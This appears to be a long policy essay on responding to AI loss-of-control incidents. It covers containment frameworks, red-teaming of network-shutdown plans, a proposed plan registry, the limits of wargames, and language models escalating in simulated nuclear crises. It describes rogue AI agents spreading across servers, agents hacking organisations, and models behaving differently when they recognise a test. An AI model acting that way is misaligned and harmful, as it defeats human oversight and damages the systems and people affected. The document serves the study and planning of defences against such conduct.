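Researchers have gone further than governments in describing what should happen after control of an AI system fails. In an early attempt in 2024, Wasil and colleagues wrote a plausible scenario for each of three threats (loss of control, theft of a model's weights and help with biological weapons). For each scenario, they asked how the federal government would detect the threat, how it would respond and where the gaps were. This is close to red-teaming, except that there is no written plan to test yet. They recommended an AI emergency unit, triggers agreed in advance and regular drills.

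The three later proposals focus on loss of control but define it differently. The last column applies each definition to the Hugging Face breach.

| Proposal | Main contribution | What counts as loss of control | Would the breach count? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wasil and colleagues, 2024 | Triggers, drills and an emergency unit | A powerful AI system escapes human control | Arguably |
| Somani and colleagues, 2025 | Criteria for detecting an incident and rules for escalating it | Oversight fails to constrain an autonomous AI, with potentially catastrophic results | Doubtful |
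| Stix and colleagues, 2025 | Limits on where AI systems work and what they may do there | Three degrees, ranked by severity and by how hard the harm is to stop | Yes, in the mildest degree |
| Gruetzemacher, 2026 | Containment measures in three classes | Nobody has control, and regaining it is extremely costly or impossible | Probably not |

A developer, a cloud company and a ministry could each adopt a different one of these definitions and disagree in the first hour about whether they had an emergency. Stix and colleagues warn that a vague definition can lead people to raise false alarms and also to miss early warnings. Their mildest degree, "deviation", helps because it gives officials a name for an event that deserves attention but not a national response.

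The part of their work they call a "playbook" is mostly about prevention. Before using an AI system, an organisation would ask how much is at stake, which tools the system needs and which permissions it can do without. They also call for emergency response plans that are easy to put into effect, but someone would have to write those plans before a red team could test them.

The other two proposals cover different halves of a response. Somani and colleagues deal with the beginning. They want governments and developers to agree on criteria for detecting an incident, and developers to train regularly in escalating one. Gruetzemacher leaves detection and verification out of scope and starts with containment. A red team should look hardest at the transition between the two halves. Gruetzemacher writes that a response should still work when detection and verification work poorly, but also that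 the most drastic measures need extremely high-confidence verification, which he concedes may not come quickly.

### Red-teaming a network shutdown

Gruetzemacher's three classes of measures are specific enough to red-team. Class 0 covers measures up to closing a single data centre. In Class 1, authorities shut down groups of data centres, disable robots or cut networks. In Class 2, they turn off power and production on a wide scale, accepting catastrophic damage to prevent something worse. If an AI system is working against its overseers, each step up needs approval from a higher level of government, and responders keep each measure in place until they have verified that the threat is gone.

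Suppose a ministry turns Class 1 into a one-line plan: "If rogue AI agents spread beyond one data centre, the minister orders internet providers to cut the affected region's networks until the agents are gone." A red team might begin with this table.

| Assumption | What would make it false | Consequence | Revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responders can still talk to one another | Their phones and email use the networks they have just cut | The providers receive the order to disconnect but not the order to reconnect | Radios, liaison officers in the providers' control rooms, and an expiry time on every order |
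| The minister may give the order | The law covers wars or natural disasters but not a software failure | The providers' lawyers refuse or ask for protection from lawsuits | A draft order that names its legal basis and that the providers' lawyers have read |
| The affected region lies in one country | The agents also run on servers abroad, or a neighbour's traffic passes through the region | The shutdown harms a neighbour and still leaves some agents running | A shared procedure for requesting a shutdown, with named contacts |

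The first problem is that the minister would cut off the responders' own communications by signing an order. In one run of Robot Insurgency, by contrast, players feared that the attacker had compromised theirs.

The risk is greater when two parts of the framework interact. Gruetzemacher suggests that protocols may be needed to start a Class 2 shutdown by default if nobody can reach the people in charge of infrastructure controls. But cutting the networks could itself make those people unreachable. If the plan's writers overlooked this, a regional internet shutdown could lead to a national power cut that no one had decided on. The default needs to distinguish between officials who have disappeared and officials whose phones are down, perhaps by requiring someone to check their offices.

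Authority is hard to settle even in a country with broad emergency powers. Section 706 of the US Communications Act lets the president take control of or close wire communications during a war or the threat of one, but lawyers could argue at length over whether an American company's malfunctioning software is a threat of war. Gruetzemacher's general framework sensibly refers to levels of authority rather than particular offices, but a ministry that copies it has to name the offices.

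Gruetzemacher lists the unsolved cross-border problem among the framework's most significant limitations. No country could manage a widespread incident without cooperating with others or violating their sovereignty. If the neighbour refuses to cooperate, the minister must choose between a partial shutdown and an act the neighbour may regard as an attack. The red team should make the ministry write down which of the two it would prefer.

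The word "until" also contains an assumption about how long the shutdown will last. Gruetzemacher proposes that authorities use a measure only when the damage from the incident is roughly as large as the damage the measure itself would do. If cutting the region's networks costs €2 billion a day and the planners expect a one-day shutdown, the incident has to threaten at least €2 billion of damage. But if checking that the agents are gone takes five days, the shutdown costs €10 billion. If officials also think there is only a 50% chance that a shutdown would prevent the damage, the incident has to threaten €20 billion to justify one. That is ten times the planners' first threshold, and they would have learned that it was too low on about the second day of the shutdown.

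### Filing plans before the crisis

Even a thorough red team inside the ministry may not know what the internet providers would do. Mengesha's proposed Scenario Response Registry would provide this information. An independent panel with rotating members would write a library of scenarios. Developers, cloud companies, infrastructure operators and agencies would each file a plan stating what would make them act, what they would do and what resources they have set aside for it. A public authority would compare the plans and look for gaps, overlaps and clashes.

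Imagine four filings for a scenario in which AI agents start damaging power stations:

| Who files | If | Then |
|---|---|---|
| AI developer | A power company reports damage | We warn every other power company that uses the model |
| Power companies | The developer warns us | We take the agents offline and run the stations by hand |
| Cloud provider | The government declares an emergency | We suspend the model for all customers |
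| Grid operator | Power stations switch to manual control | We balance supply using forecasts from the same model |

Each plan is sensible by itself, but together they contain a gap and a conflict. The first power company hit has no trigger of its own, so it waits for a warning that the developer sends only after hearing about damage. The conflict is that the cloud provider would suspend the forecasting model just when the grid operator depends on it most. A clerk comparing the plans could find both problems in an afternoon, but they might take a day to surface in a real emergency.

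The registry would then be a kind of permanent red team for the connections between organisations. Mengesha's minimum version has only a set of scenarios, willing participants, a body to review the filings and regular tabletop exercises, and it could start in one country or industry. The proposal itself would still need to withstand critical scrutiny.

A useful filing reveals weaknesses, and a developer's filing may also reveal what its unreleased models can do. Mengesha suggests that the scenarios could be open while only the relevant organisations and the authority see the responses. The authority could restrict access further by telling each organisation only about the conflicts that involve it. The grid operator needs to know that its forecasts will disappear, but it doesn't need the cloud provider's whole plan. But everyone would then depend on the authority's staff to spot the problems.

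A company can file an impressive plan and never carry it out. Mengesha would reward good plans with lighter regulation, access to public computing or eligibility for government contracts, and make companies forfeit a bond if they fail to act when their own trigger is met. If suspending a model costs a company $50 million and there is a 50% chance that the authority could prove the trigger was met, the bond has to exceed $100 million for suspension to be cheaper. Companies would also file triggers that hardly anything could meet, so the authority would have to set minimum triggers.

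Mengesha doesn't discuss liability, which may be the biggest practical obstacle. If a power company promises to switch to manual control within an hour but takes three, victims can use that promise against it in court, so its lawyers will advise it to promise only "appropriate measures". The law could stop courts from using a filing as evidence while still letting victims sue over what the company did. American aviation has a similar compromise: pilots who report their own unintentional mistakes to a confidential system run by NASA can usually avoid a penalty, but investigators can still act on accidents and crimes. A company with this protection would have less to fear from breaking its promise, so enforcement would depend more on the bond.

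An adversary who knows the triggers can stay just below them or set them off on purpose. If a government plans to cut a region's networks when three utilities report rogue agents, a hostile state might try to produce three false reports so that the government cuts the networks itself. Secrecy helps, but the registry would be a very attractive target because it would hold everybody's plans. The authority could leave exact thresholds with the organisations that set them, and no disruptive measure should depend on unchecked reports.

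These objections make a registry of minor actions look much more promising than one of drastic actions. A promise to telephone the grid operator before suspending a model takes little effort to keep, reveals little and is easy to verify, whereas all the objections apply to a promise to shut down a profitable product or a country's networks. A first registry could leave out drastic actions and would still have exposed both faults in the table.

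### What makes a red team useful?

In the summer of 2002, the US military held Millennium Challenge, an exercise with about 13,500 participants that cost roughly $250 million. It tested new ideas about fighting with superior information and fast communications. Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine general, commanded the enemy side. He sent orders by motorcycle messenger to avoid electronic surveillance, and his simulated attack with missiles and small boats sank 16 ships in the American fleet.

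The organisers refloated the fleet and continued. They also made Van Riper's side switch on air-defence radars so that American forces could destroy them, and barred it from firing on some of the aircraft bringing in troops. Van Riper gave up his command partway through and complained that the exercise had become scripted.

General Peter Pace, then vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, argued that it was better to revive the defeated side and learn for another 13 days than to stop on the first day. Thousands of real troops had come to practise particular operations, and sending them home would have wasted their time. Others disputed whether so many small boats could have done so much damage outside a simulation.

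Restarting the exercise was probably right. But the same event was used both to train troops and to test a new theory, and the restrictions imposed to save the training made the test invalid. The command that ran the exercise later acknowledged in its report that it had limited the enemy's freedom so much that the outcome was scripted. An American victory under those rules was not evidence for the theory. The sinking of the fleet was also a result, though a debatable one, and the command should have addressed it before changing the rules.

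Van Riper was independent because he was retired. His superiors couldn't damage his career, and he could walk out and talk about it. A developer's red team is less independent if its members report to the executive who wants to release the model. NIST, NSA and CISA recommend that developers work with independent outside auditors and evaluators. A ministry could borrow a team from another department.

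However, outsiders may not know where to look. Besides the plan, a red team needs access to the contracts, the duty rosters and the people who work the night shift. Without these, it tends to produce criticisms that are true of every plan, such as "communication may be difficult". A workable compromise is to pair two outsiders with an insider who won't have to defend the plan afterwards.

Van Riper's side had no guarantee that anyone would respond to its findings. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry has called for red teams in civil emergency planning, and they could fail for the same reason. An organisation can guard against this by agreeing beforehand that a named person will reply to each finding in writing within, say, 30 days. The reply can be a change to the plan, evidence that the red team is wrong, or a signed statement that the organisation accepts the risk. The last option is important because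 some risks are too expensive to remove, and a minister who has to sign for one will usually ask what it would cost to fix. On day 31, the red team repeats its test by ringing the emergency number again.

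## What can a tabletop exercise not tell us?

A tabletop exercise mostly produces a record of what people said about an invented crisis, whereas a red team can call an emergency number and find out whether anyone answers. Researchers have argued since at least the 1960s about how much such records can teach us, and much of the evidence on how institutions would respond to an AI catastrophe consists of them.

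### Knowledge or vivid experience?

In 1964 three researchers at RAND, Robert Levine, Thomas Schelling and William Jones, debated the value of crisis games in drafts they circulated through RAND's internal mail. In 1991 Levine thought the issues were still relevant and published the whole exchange as RAND's *Crisis Games 27 Years Later*, according to *Crisis Games and RAND* (2007).

Levine was sceptical of the games, though a RAND memorandum records that he had played in them himself. He worried that people who spend a day in one plausible crisis come to think it probable, because they haven't experienced any of the others. He also thought a game may not even be a good source of hypotheses, since it combines invented history with stand-in leaders who lack the real leaders' characteristics, and that if a result can be phrased as a policy conclusion, somebody will probably read it as one.

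Proud Prophet, a 1983 American wargame, ended in a simulated nuclear exchange. The European Leadership Network's *Play to prevent* (2025) says the game shocked its participants and helped shift US policy away from the idea that leaders could control nuclear escalation. The new policy may well have been wiser, but one game can show only that one group failed to control escalation. Levine's objection therefore applies even to a game that people remember as a success.

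Schelling replied that games can do something no analyst can do alone. By "game" he meant only an exercise in which at least two separate groups make decisions without knowing what the others are planning. Such groups can misread a signal or refuse to believe a sincere promise. A single team can't produce a real misunderstanding because its members know what they meant. In a 1987 essay, which *Thomas Schelling a person cannot draw up a list of things* (2020) quotes at length, he proposed an "impossibility theorem" that nobody can "draw up a list of the things that would never occur to him".

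He also compared a game to a drawing with a hidden face. The artist knows where the face is and so can't judge how hard it is to find, which means someone else has to look. Similarly, the organisers of the cloud exercise described earlier know that a second copy of the model is dormant abroad, so they have to watch players to learn whether anyone would think to check for it.

Jones argued more modestly that extrapolating a crisis from today's newspapers is imperfect but better than preparing to fight the last war again. In a later guide, *On Free-Form Gaming* (Jones, 1985), he added that the continued use of these games suggests that people find them useful. That is weak evidence, since organisations keep plenty of habits that do them no good. Jones also thanked the colleagues who distrusted gaming too much to take part, because they reminded him that more orderly methods were often available.

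Schelling's theorem is true, but it justifies fewer exercises than it seems to. A planner needs other people to supply the missing idea, but they can often do that without a game, as the doctor did by reading the warning about the water. Games have a special advantage when the surprise comes from groups that can't see one another's plans. RAND's Day After sessions mostly lack such groups, but free play and the cloud exercise, which uses separate rooms, have them.

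In his chapter *What Can You Learn from a Game?* (1996), Edward Parson judges games by their purpose. According to the summary in *Parson* (2007), he found them unsuitable for most experiments, because nobody can repeat a complex game under controlled conditions. He also doubted that they could teach decision-makers what a problem is really like. To do that, the designers must have understood something true and lasting that the decision-makers haven't, and it must matter more in practice than what the decision-makers already know. He saw more value in using games to help people think creatively, and thought they were a promising way to combine technical knowledge with political and economic knowledge.

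Organisers of AI exercises often want both to teach officials about a danger and to collect their views as findings. These aims conflict because if a minister says after two hours that rogue AI agents are a serious threat, that may show only that the briefing was persuasive.

Robert Rubel, who chaired the wargaming department at the US Naval War College, offers a way to settle part of the RAND dispute. In *The Epistemology of War Gaming* (2006), he describes most knowledge from games as "indicative", meaning that it points to what might happen and what might cause it. But games can also produce firmer knowledge. In one homeland security game, a state emergency agency learned that it had to formally request federal help and could not just expect it to arrive, a rule that also applied outside the game.

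Players bring facts about their own organisations into an exercise, such as which office must sign an order or whether anyone has a contact at the cloud provider. These facts can be checked afterwards, even if the scenario was unrealistic. A conclusion about how the crisis would unfold depends on the scenario, and nobody can check it. CISA clearly gained knowledge when it found out whom to call at each company, but a prediction that the US and China would work together against a rogue AI is closer to what worried Levine.

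### When the script decides

Designers can build a finding into an exercise without noticing. Rubel distinguishes games in which fixed rules determine the outcome of each move from games in which umpires decide. Umpires sometimes choose the situation they need for the next stage and then work backwards to decide what happened. He imagines two naval games in which several ships of one type sink. In one of them, the umpires sank the ships on purpose to see how commanders would handle the reports, so those losses are not evidence that the type is vulnerable, though an analyst might take them as such.

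Robot Insurgency used the Day After format, in which the crisis gets worse in turn 2 whatever the players decide. So the fact that the agents spread in all four runs is not evidence that the players' first response would have failed.

Jones admits that this kind of gaming is "peculiarly reflective" of its designer's point of view. The bias does limited damage if readers can see the script and separate what it imposed from what the players chose. Parson proposes a critical debrief in which players may challenge the design itself. A stronger check would be to have two teams write separate versions of the crisis, one expecting developers to hide incidents and the other expecting them to report promptly. If players in both versions find they lack the same legal power, the designers' opinions probably didn't produce that result.

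Sponsors can also distort the findings after the exercise is over. Rubel calls results "whispers" when they are easy to ignore because they are subtle or unwelcome. His example is the game that Japanese naval staff played before the Battle of Midway in 1942. Historians often cite the umpires' decision to bring a sunken Japanese carrier back into play as proof of arrogance, but Rubel defends it because a very unlikely dice roll had sunk the carrier. The serious mistake was not answering honestly when somebody asked what would happen if American carriers ambushed the fleet while it was attacking Midway, as they soon did. An honest answer would have undone the plan, and the planners had no time to write another.

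An AI company that runs its own exercises could drop an awkward question just as easily, and outsiders would never hear of it. Hiring a contractor doesn't fully solve the problem, since a contractor who hopes for more work has a reason to please the company. Rubel recommends disinterested analysts who are protected from dismissal and report directly to the head of the organisation. Such failures are common enough in professional military gaming that CNA, a research organisation, devoted a paper to them. *Wargame Pathologies* (2004) came out of long discussions between CNA and the Naval War College.

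### Who plays, and what they have to lose

Jones insists on players who know how the organisations they represent behave. Without them, he writes, a game is at best a training game and at worst useless. But few people have that knowledge, and Rubel notes that organisers tend to invite the same senior figures to game after game. He describes a military organisation that gave a finding more weight each time it came up in a new game. This mostly counted experts' comments, so one expert who kept repeating a favourite theory could make it count as well supported. Organisers of AI exercises can reduce this problem by recording who has played before and counting how many different people raise a finding, rather than how often it comes up.

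Even the right people behave differently when nothing is at stake. Rubel says players tend to be too aggressive because nobody dies, no field commander protests, and the game ends before anyone has to live with the consequences. In Cold War games, players often lost groups of amphibious ships they had carelessly left exposed. In an AI exercise, a minister can cut off a region's networks without facing harm to patients, angry voters or the financial cost.

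This bias makes drastic action easier in an exercise than it would be in reality, so a group's readiness to order a shutdown is weak evidence of what a real cabinet would do. Reluctance is more informative. For example, the European ministers found it awkward to act against a developer that their government had backed, even though the embarrassment was only pretend, and a real government would probably find it harder.

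Low stakes can also be useful. Schelling pointed out that players can try policies they wouldn't yet want to propose seriously and can criticise their own agencies while playing a role. For example, an official playing someone else might say "my ministry would be too slow", which they would never write in a memo.

Compressed time can produce a false finding. The Naval War College's Global game in 2000 put players on the brink of a war in which fast decisions would prevent terrible losses. A small group of experts played the national leadership and, under pressure from the game's directors, decided quickly and aggressively. The naval players could therefore strike first and win easily, and the assessors afterwards praised the speed of networked command. Rubel, who watched the game, thought that conclusion was invalid because the leadership group was unrealistic. An AI exercise in which the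 president approves everything within thirty seconds would overstate the value of faster detection in the same way.

Organisers can put the delay back, as the cloud exercise does. Whether they can then draw conclusions about procedures is disputed. Jones says that free-form games can't represent all the staffs at work in a real crisis, and that using them to test staff procedures is ill-advised. In the games he describes, the clock usually stops while the teams deliberate. Rubel is more hopeful about games that place players in separate cells with real communications equipment, because the players really do command and communicate, even though the war is imaginary. Analysts can treat records of that activity like experimental data, although a single run gives little confidence.

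The cloud exercise relies on Rubel's argument. If the developer's lawyer takes 25 minutes to approve a call to the government, the delay is real. But the exercise lasts only 90 minutes, so it can't show how the same lawyer would perform after two nights without sleep.

Wargamers disparagingly call a discussion presented as a game a BOGSAT, a "Bunch of Guys Sitting around a Table". Rubel says that if the data from an event consist only of what participants said, no real game took place. Many AI tabletops would fail that test. They can still be useful because colleagues can check some statements, such as a lawyer's claim that no statute covers an order. But a player's promise doesn't establish a capability, so the after-action report should record it as a claim and name the person who can test it in a drill.

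A smooth exercise can leave everyone too confident. Rubel says that sponsors may declare a large game a success while players and observers criticise it severely in private. A group may also have coped because the script happened to suit its plan, and it would take more runs to find out.

### How many runs are enough?

Suppose that 30% of all the groups that might play the cloud exercise would forget to warn the hospitals. The chance that four groups in a row all remember to warn them is 0.7⁴, or 24%, so the failure appears at least once in 76% of four-run series. With ten runs, it appears at least once 97% of the time. A handful of runs is therefore likely to show that a common failure can happen, but much less likely to reveal a rare one. A failure that affects 5% of groups would appear in only 19% of four-run series and 40% of ten-run series.

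A few runs also give a poor estimate of how often a failure happens. The table gives the range of true rates that fit each result, using a two-sided 95% interval.

| Runs in which the failure appeared | True rates that fit |
|---|---|
| 0 of 4 | 0% to 60% |
| 1 of 4 | 1% to 81% |
| 4 of 4 | 40% to 100% |
| 10 of 10 | 69% to 100% |

The third row is the most surprising, because it means that a problem that affected every group in Robot Insurgency might affect fewer than half of all groups. If the true rate were 40%, all four groups would fail 0.4⁴ of the time, or 2.6%. That is just above the 2.5% cut-off at each end of the interval, so the result can't quite rule out a rate of 40%. A clean record also calls for caution, because the first row shows that four successful runs are compatible with a failure that occurs 60% of the time.

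These ranges assume that the runs are independent, but the runs share a script and often a facilitator, and their players may come from the same few organisations. Statisticians estimate the equivalent number of independent runs as *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*), where *n* is the number of runs and *r* is the correlation between them. If *r* is 0.5, an invented but plausible value, four runs are equivalent to 1.6 independent ones and ten to 1.8, and adding more runs never brings the total to 2. The organisers would learn more from a second script by different writers than from six more sessions with the first.

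Jones thinks games can't be compared mechanically, but he finds it useful to check whether a proposed measure "survives" several of them. Rubel advises analysts to collect different flaws from different games and not to attach significance to how many times something happens. For an AI exercise, this suggests that the report should list each failure with enough detail for someone to check it, rather than rank failures by frequency, which would look more scientific but mean less.

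### An opponent nobody has met

The most important actor in an AI exercise may be a system that doesn't exist yet, whereas the organisers of a flood exercise know how water behaves. The European Leadership Network describes a version of this problem in nuclear wargames, whose designers have to represent military AI systems that are classified and not yet built. In a loss-of-control exercise, the designers have to guess the system's aims as well as its abilities.

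A human player can stand in for the AI but can't work at machine speed or split into a thousand copies. Dice are also a poor substitute, and Rubel objects to using them for parts of reality that nobody has modelled. In one classroom game, a small fleet beat a much larger one after a run of lucky rolls that had about a three in ten thousand chance of happening, and a student complained that it was "a dice game, not a capabilities game". When *Intelligence Rising* uses dice to decide whether an advanced AI is safe, the results reflect odds that the game's designers chose.

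Scenario planning and red-teaming don't produce evidence about what a future AI would do, but they can test how people act when they don't know. Organisers could test the same response plan against an AI that stops when told, one that pretends to stop and one that is merely broken, without telling players which they face. A plan that works only against an AI that stops when told is a bad one, however real systems turn out to behave.

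An AI crisis may also develop faster than people can meet, and an exercise that stops the clock for discussion can hide this. Suppose rogue agents double the number of servers they occupy every ten minutes. During a 40-minute cabinet discussion, 40 servers become 640. If the clock is stopped, there are still 40 when the ministers finish, and their plan looks adequate. Organisers can fix this by showing the rising number on a screen while the ministers talk. If every group finishes too late, someone below the cabinet needs the power to act first.

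AI scenarios also age within months, so organisers can't assume that players would still react as earlier groups did. In 2025, when RAND first ran Robot Insurgency, AI agents that broke into other organisations' systems were mostly fictional. Mapping Ignorance's *The 'WarGames' problem* (2026) reports that in 2026 OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face and government sites, Anthropic's Claude hacked four companies and Google's Gemini hacked three. Players who have read about these incidents might suspect an AI agent sooner than the 2025 groups would have, or they might dismiss the first signs as another test gone wrong.

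Deven Desai, the law professor who wrote the article, also objects to the idea that agents "go rogue", arguing that software pursues its objective by any means its makers failed to rule out. If he is right, a script that presents the AI as an independent enemy will lead players to ask how to defeat it, when they might make more progress by asking the developer what it told the agent to do.

Some findings go out of date faster than others. An estimate of how fast agents spread could be wrong after the next model release, while a gap in legal powers remains until a legislature acts. Organisers could set a deadline for rechecking each finding.

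### Can language models supply the missing players?

RAND needed 119 people to play Viral Uplift ten times. A language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, could play every role in a thousand games, with no people to schedule. The wargamers Dustin League and William Dawson see this as a chance to make wargaming more scientific. In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (2026), they complain that most of the self-described "analytic" wargames they have reviewed lack adequate statistics and control runs. Whether AI players would help depends on how closely they resemble people.

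The most direct comparison of human and simulated teams is now old. In *Human vs. Machine*, Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024) had 214 national security experts, in 48 teams, play a game in which they advised the US president on a crisis with China near the Taiwan Strait. In the first move, teams set rules for a new AI-enabled weapon. In the second, they responded after the weapon had misfired and caused Chinese casualties. Three OpenAI models simulated teams in the same game, with 80 games for each set-up.

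| Players | Actions, out of 21, with no significant difference from human teams | Chance of aggressive action in move two after de-escalatory action in move one |
|---|---|---|
| Human teams | – | 65% |
| GPT-3.5 | 16 | 85% |
| GPT-4 | 10 | 73% |
| GPT-4o | 9 | 86% |

The newer models did not behave more like people on the first measure, so a more capable model is not necessarily a more human player. The totals alone would make the simulated discussions look better than they were. The imaginary advisers made short statements and hardly ever disagreed, which Lamparth and colleagues call "farcical harmony". Describing everyone on a team as a strict pacifist or an aggressive sociopath made no significant difference to the team's decisions.

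This is a serious defect in a coordination exercise, because the failures that matter arise when a lawyer, an engineer and a minister want different things. Lamparth and colleagues expected better models to hold better discussions. Today's models are far more capable, but someone would need to repeat the comparison to find out whether they also argue like a real committee.

The CIA and In-Q-Tel have tried using AI to help human players instead of replacing them. *Snow Globe Multi-Player AI System* (Brennan, Grunspan and colleagues, 2025) describes software that can advise players, act as allies or enemies, write injects and judge the results of open-ended moves. In-Q-Tel had already used it for scenarios about responding to AI incidents. In April 2025, six people used it to work out a strategy for an invented geopolitical crisis. Each had an AI assistant with a set temperament, such as "Pacifist"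 or "Tactician".

Three-quarters of those who answered a survey question said that their assistant had suggested a course of action they hadn't considered. This bears on Schelling's theorem, since software may be able to supply some of the ideas that would never occur to a planner. But there were six players, and three-quarters of six isn't a whole number, so some of them can't have answered. The survey figures would fit three people out of four. All the respondents also said their assistant "seemed accurate", which measures their trust in it rather than its accuracy.

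Snow Globe's developers also had some trouble making characters distinct. In an early test, assistants tailored to individual players behaved surprisingly alike. Mistral 7B, a small model, often drifted towards diplomacy whatever personality it was given, and a larger model did so less. An exercise that used the small model for every foreign government might therefore make those governments seem reasonable only because of the model's tendency towards diplomacy. Brennan and colleagues say they aren't trying to replicate human specialists.

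### Why do AI players escalate?

Two sets of games in 2026 show how much the results can depend on the rules. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash lead rival nuclear powers in 21 games. Each turn, both sides assessed the situation, predicted the other's move, announced an intention and then secretly chose an action, which could contradict the announcement. The options ran from surrender to all-out nuclear war. No model gave in or withdrew, and according to League and Dawson, tactical nuclear weapons were used in 95% of the games, which would be 20 of the 21.

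League and Dawson expected the same when they simulated their own crisis between two nuclear-armed countries. In their first version, the AI players chose their own goals and avoided war, though they did stage nuclear demonstrations. In the second, one side received new tactical nuclear weapons, and the players still found a way out of the crisis. In the third, that side also had the explicit objective of settling a border dispute on its own terms, and the players used nuclear weapons.

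League and Dawson suggest that the escalation comes from the game's objectives. Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, attribute it to the models' training text, which they think has many arguments for coercion and relatively few for backing down. The third version is some evidence that objectives matter, since League and Dawson changed little else. But they ran each version only a few times. Their players also wrote their own moves, while Payne's chose from a list, so they can't tell which difference explains why the two studies' results differ. Both explanations could be true if an objective brings out a tendency the models learned in training.

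Payne's games are another sign that the rules matter. Claude won all three of its games against GPT-5.2 when there was no deadline and lost all three when there was one. An analyst who had run only the games without a deadline would have confidently ranked Claude above GPT-5.2, and that ranking would have been wrong for the games with a deadline.

The language of the instructions may also affect the outcome. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike? Try Asking It in Japanese* (2026) describes an experiment that fixes nine rounds of an escalating crisis and asks a model to decide only the tenth, varying only the language. The title suggests that the model was less likely to recommend a strike in Japanese. Some models also refuse to answer direct questions about using nuclear weapons, which could make a simulated government look restrained when the model has simply not answered.

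RUSI's *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War* reports simulations in which nuclear use, when it occurred, usually stayed limited. Its author reached similar conclusions from tabletop exercises with people. The agreement is only partly reassuring, because the same analyst interpreted both. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) recounts how Payne's 95% figure became a newspaper headline about "bloodthirsty" AI. Levine predicted in 1964 that readers would treat game results this way.

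Researchers could settle a good part of the dispute with more games. They could vary whether players have an objective and whether they choose moves from a list or freely, then test all four combinations with three different models. Playing each combination 50 times per model would take 600 games, which is impractical with generals but easy with software. If escalation depended on the objective in every model, League and Dawson's explanation would gain support. If some models escalated in all four combinations and others in none, the models' training would look more important.

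Such a study would provide evidence about AI players, but it wouldn't show how often human committees fail, because games played with one model share that model's habits as well as the script. Language models make it possible to run a thousand games, but with the same correlation of 0.5 as before, those games give no more information than two independent runs.

Exercises played by AI models are more useful for finding failures than for estimating how often they would happen. Organisers could have a model play the cloud exercise several hundred times before any official sees it, then read the strangest games and check whether the same things could happen in real life. A current model might also play a rogue agent better than a human volunteer, although it may behave differently if it recognises that it is in a game. If ministers start using AI advisers in emergencies, an exercise that includes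 those advisers tests part of the real institution, which is one reason League and Dawson want AI advisers in wargames.

Payne argues that researchers need to calibrate simulations of this kind against what they know of human reasoning. For the cloud exercise, that would mean giving the same script to ten human groups and several models, then comparing when each first warned the government and how many conflicting orders it gave. If the human groups gave conflicting orders and the models never did, the organisers would know not to use the models to study who is in charge.

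## Have exercises improved real responses?

An exercise improves a real response only if it reveals a problem that later occurs, somebody fixes the problem, and the fix makes a difference. People who call an exercise prophetic usually mean only that it revealed the problem. The table applies these three tests to five exercises that simulated an event before it happened.

| Exercise | Real event, and gap before it | Did it foresee the problem? | Did anyone act on it? | Did that help? |
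|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIGMA II-64 | Bombing of North Vietnam, 6 months | Broadly | No | – |
| Hurricane Pam | Hurricane Katrina, 13 months | Largely | In part | A little |
| Cygnus | Covid-19 in Britain, 39 months | In part | In part, and late | In one respect |
| Crimson Contagion | Covid-19 in the United States, 5 months | Largely | Hardly | No sign of it |
| South Korean tabletop | Covid-19 in South Korea, 5 weeks | Closely | Yes | Probably |

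These exercises are famous because the events they rehearsed later happened, so they can't show how often rehearsal improves a response. Inquiries are held only after real disasters, and a fault that someone fixed after an exercise may never become known. The cases are better evidence of where institutions lose the lessons of an exercise.

### Hurricane Pam and Katrina

In July 2004 FEMA brought officials from about 50 organisations to Baton Rouge, Louisiana, for five days to plan for a hurricane scenario called Hurricane Pam. In the scenario, a storm with 120-mph winds pushed water over the levees around New Orleans, drove a million people from their homes and, by the planners' estimate, killed more than 60,000. Thirteen months later, Hurricane Katrina flooded about 80% of the city. The real disaster resembled the scenario, although several levees broke and the death toll was far lower,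 between about 1,400 and 1,800 depending on the count.

Pam was closer to a workshop than a test, because the participants spent much of the week drafting a response plan. Transport planning still needed a lot of work when they left. FEMA put off follow-up sessions for lack of money, and the plan was still a draft when Katrina arrived. Thousands of people sheltered in the Superdome, the city's stadium, and the large-scale evacuation by bus began only about three days after landfall.

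A House committee concluded in *A Failure of Initiative* (2006) that governments had only partly implemented Pam's lessons. Some officials told investigators that Pam had still helped, because people from different agencies had met and begun planning rescues and medical care together. A finished plan would probably have helped more, though it couldn't have prevented every bad decision that week.

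The federal government had also rehearsed on a much larger scale. The Congressional Research Service's *National Level Exercises* (2026) notes that the government held two of its TOPOFF ("top officials") exercises before Katrina, and that a Senate report still found agencies largely unprepared. Every TOPOFF scenario was a terrorist attack with weapons of mass destruction. This partly excuses the failure, but officials need to know who is in charge and where the buses are after either an attack or a flood. Twenty years after Katrina, Congress's audit office, GAO, reported that FEMA and state and local governments still had trouble preparing for large disasters.

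### Three rehearsals for a pandemic

In October 2016 about 950 people took part in Exercise Cygnus, a three-day British simulation of a flu pandemic. According to Peters, in *Lloyd*, an article for a local-government magazine, the final report found that the country's preparedness was "not currently sufficient to cope with the extreme demands of a severe pandemic". Cygnus also showed that social care would struggle to take in patients hospitals needed to discharge. In spring 2020, care homes were among the places Covid-19 hit hardest.

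However, Cygnus began several weeks into the outbreak, when it was too late to contain the virus, so players had little reason to discuss testing and tracing. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry found that test, trace and isolate systems had been neglected, according to a summary by NHS Providers (2024), which represents English health service trusts. Exercise Alice, a smaller event in February 2016, dealt with an outbreak of MERS, which is caused by a coronavirus. Its participants discussed quarantine, contact tracing and protective equipment, so the two exercises together covered a good deal of what went wrong.

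Work on Cygnus's recommendations was slow. By 2019 it was running two years late, according to The Week's *Brexit, Matt Hancock and black swans*, and preparations for leaving the European Union without a deal then delayed it further. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's first report, *Module 1* (2024), includes a section headed "A lack of action" in its chapter on learning from experience. The flu strategy that Cygnus tested dated from 2011, and the government formally replaced it only in 2026.

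One piece of follow-up did help. After Cygnus, officials drafted a law with emergency powers for a flu pandemic, and they used it as the basis for the Coronavirus Act, which Parliament passed within days in March 2020. Keeping a draft law ready requires no warehouse or trained staff on standby, and others can still use it after everyone who wrote it has left.

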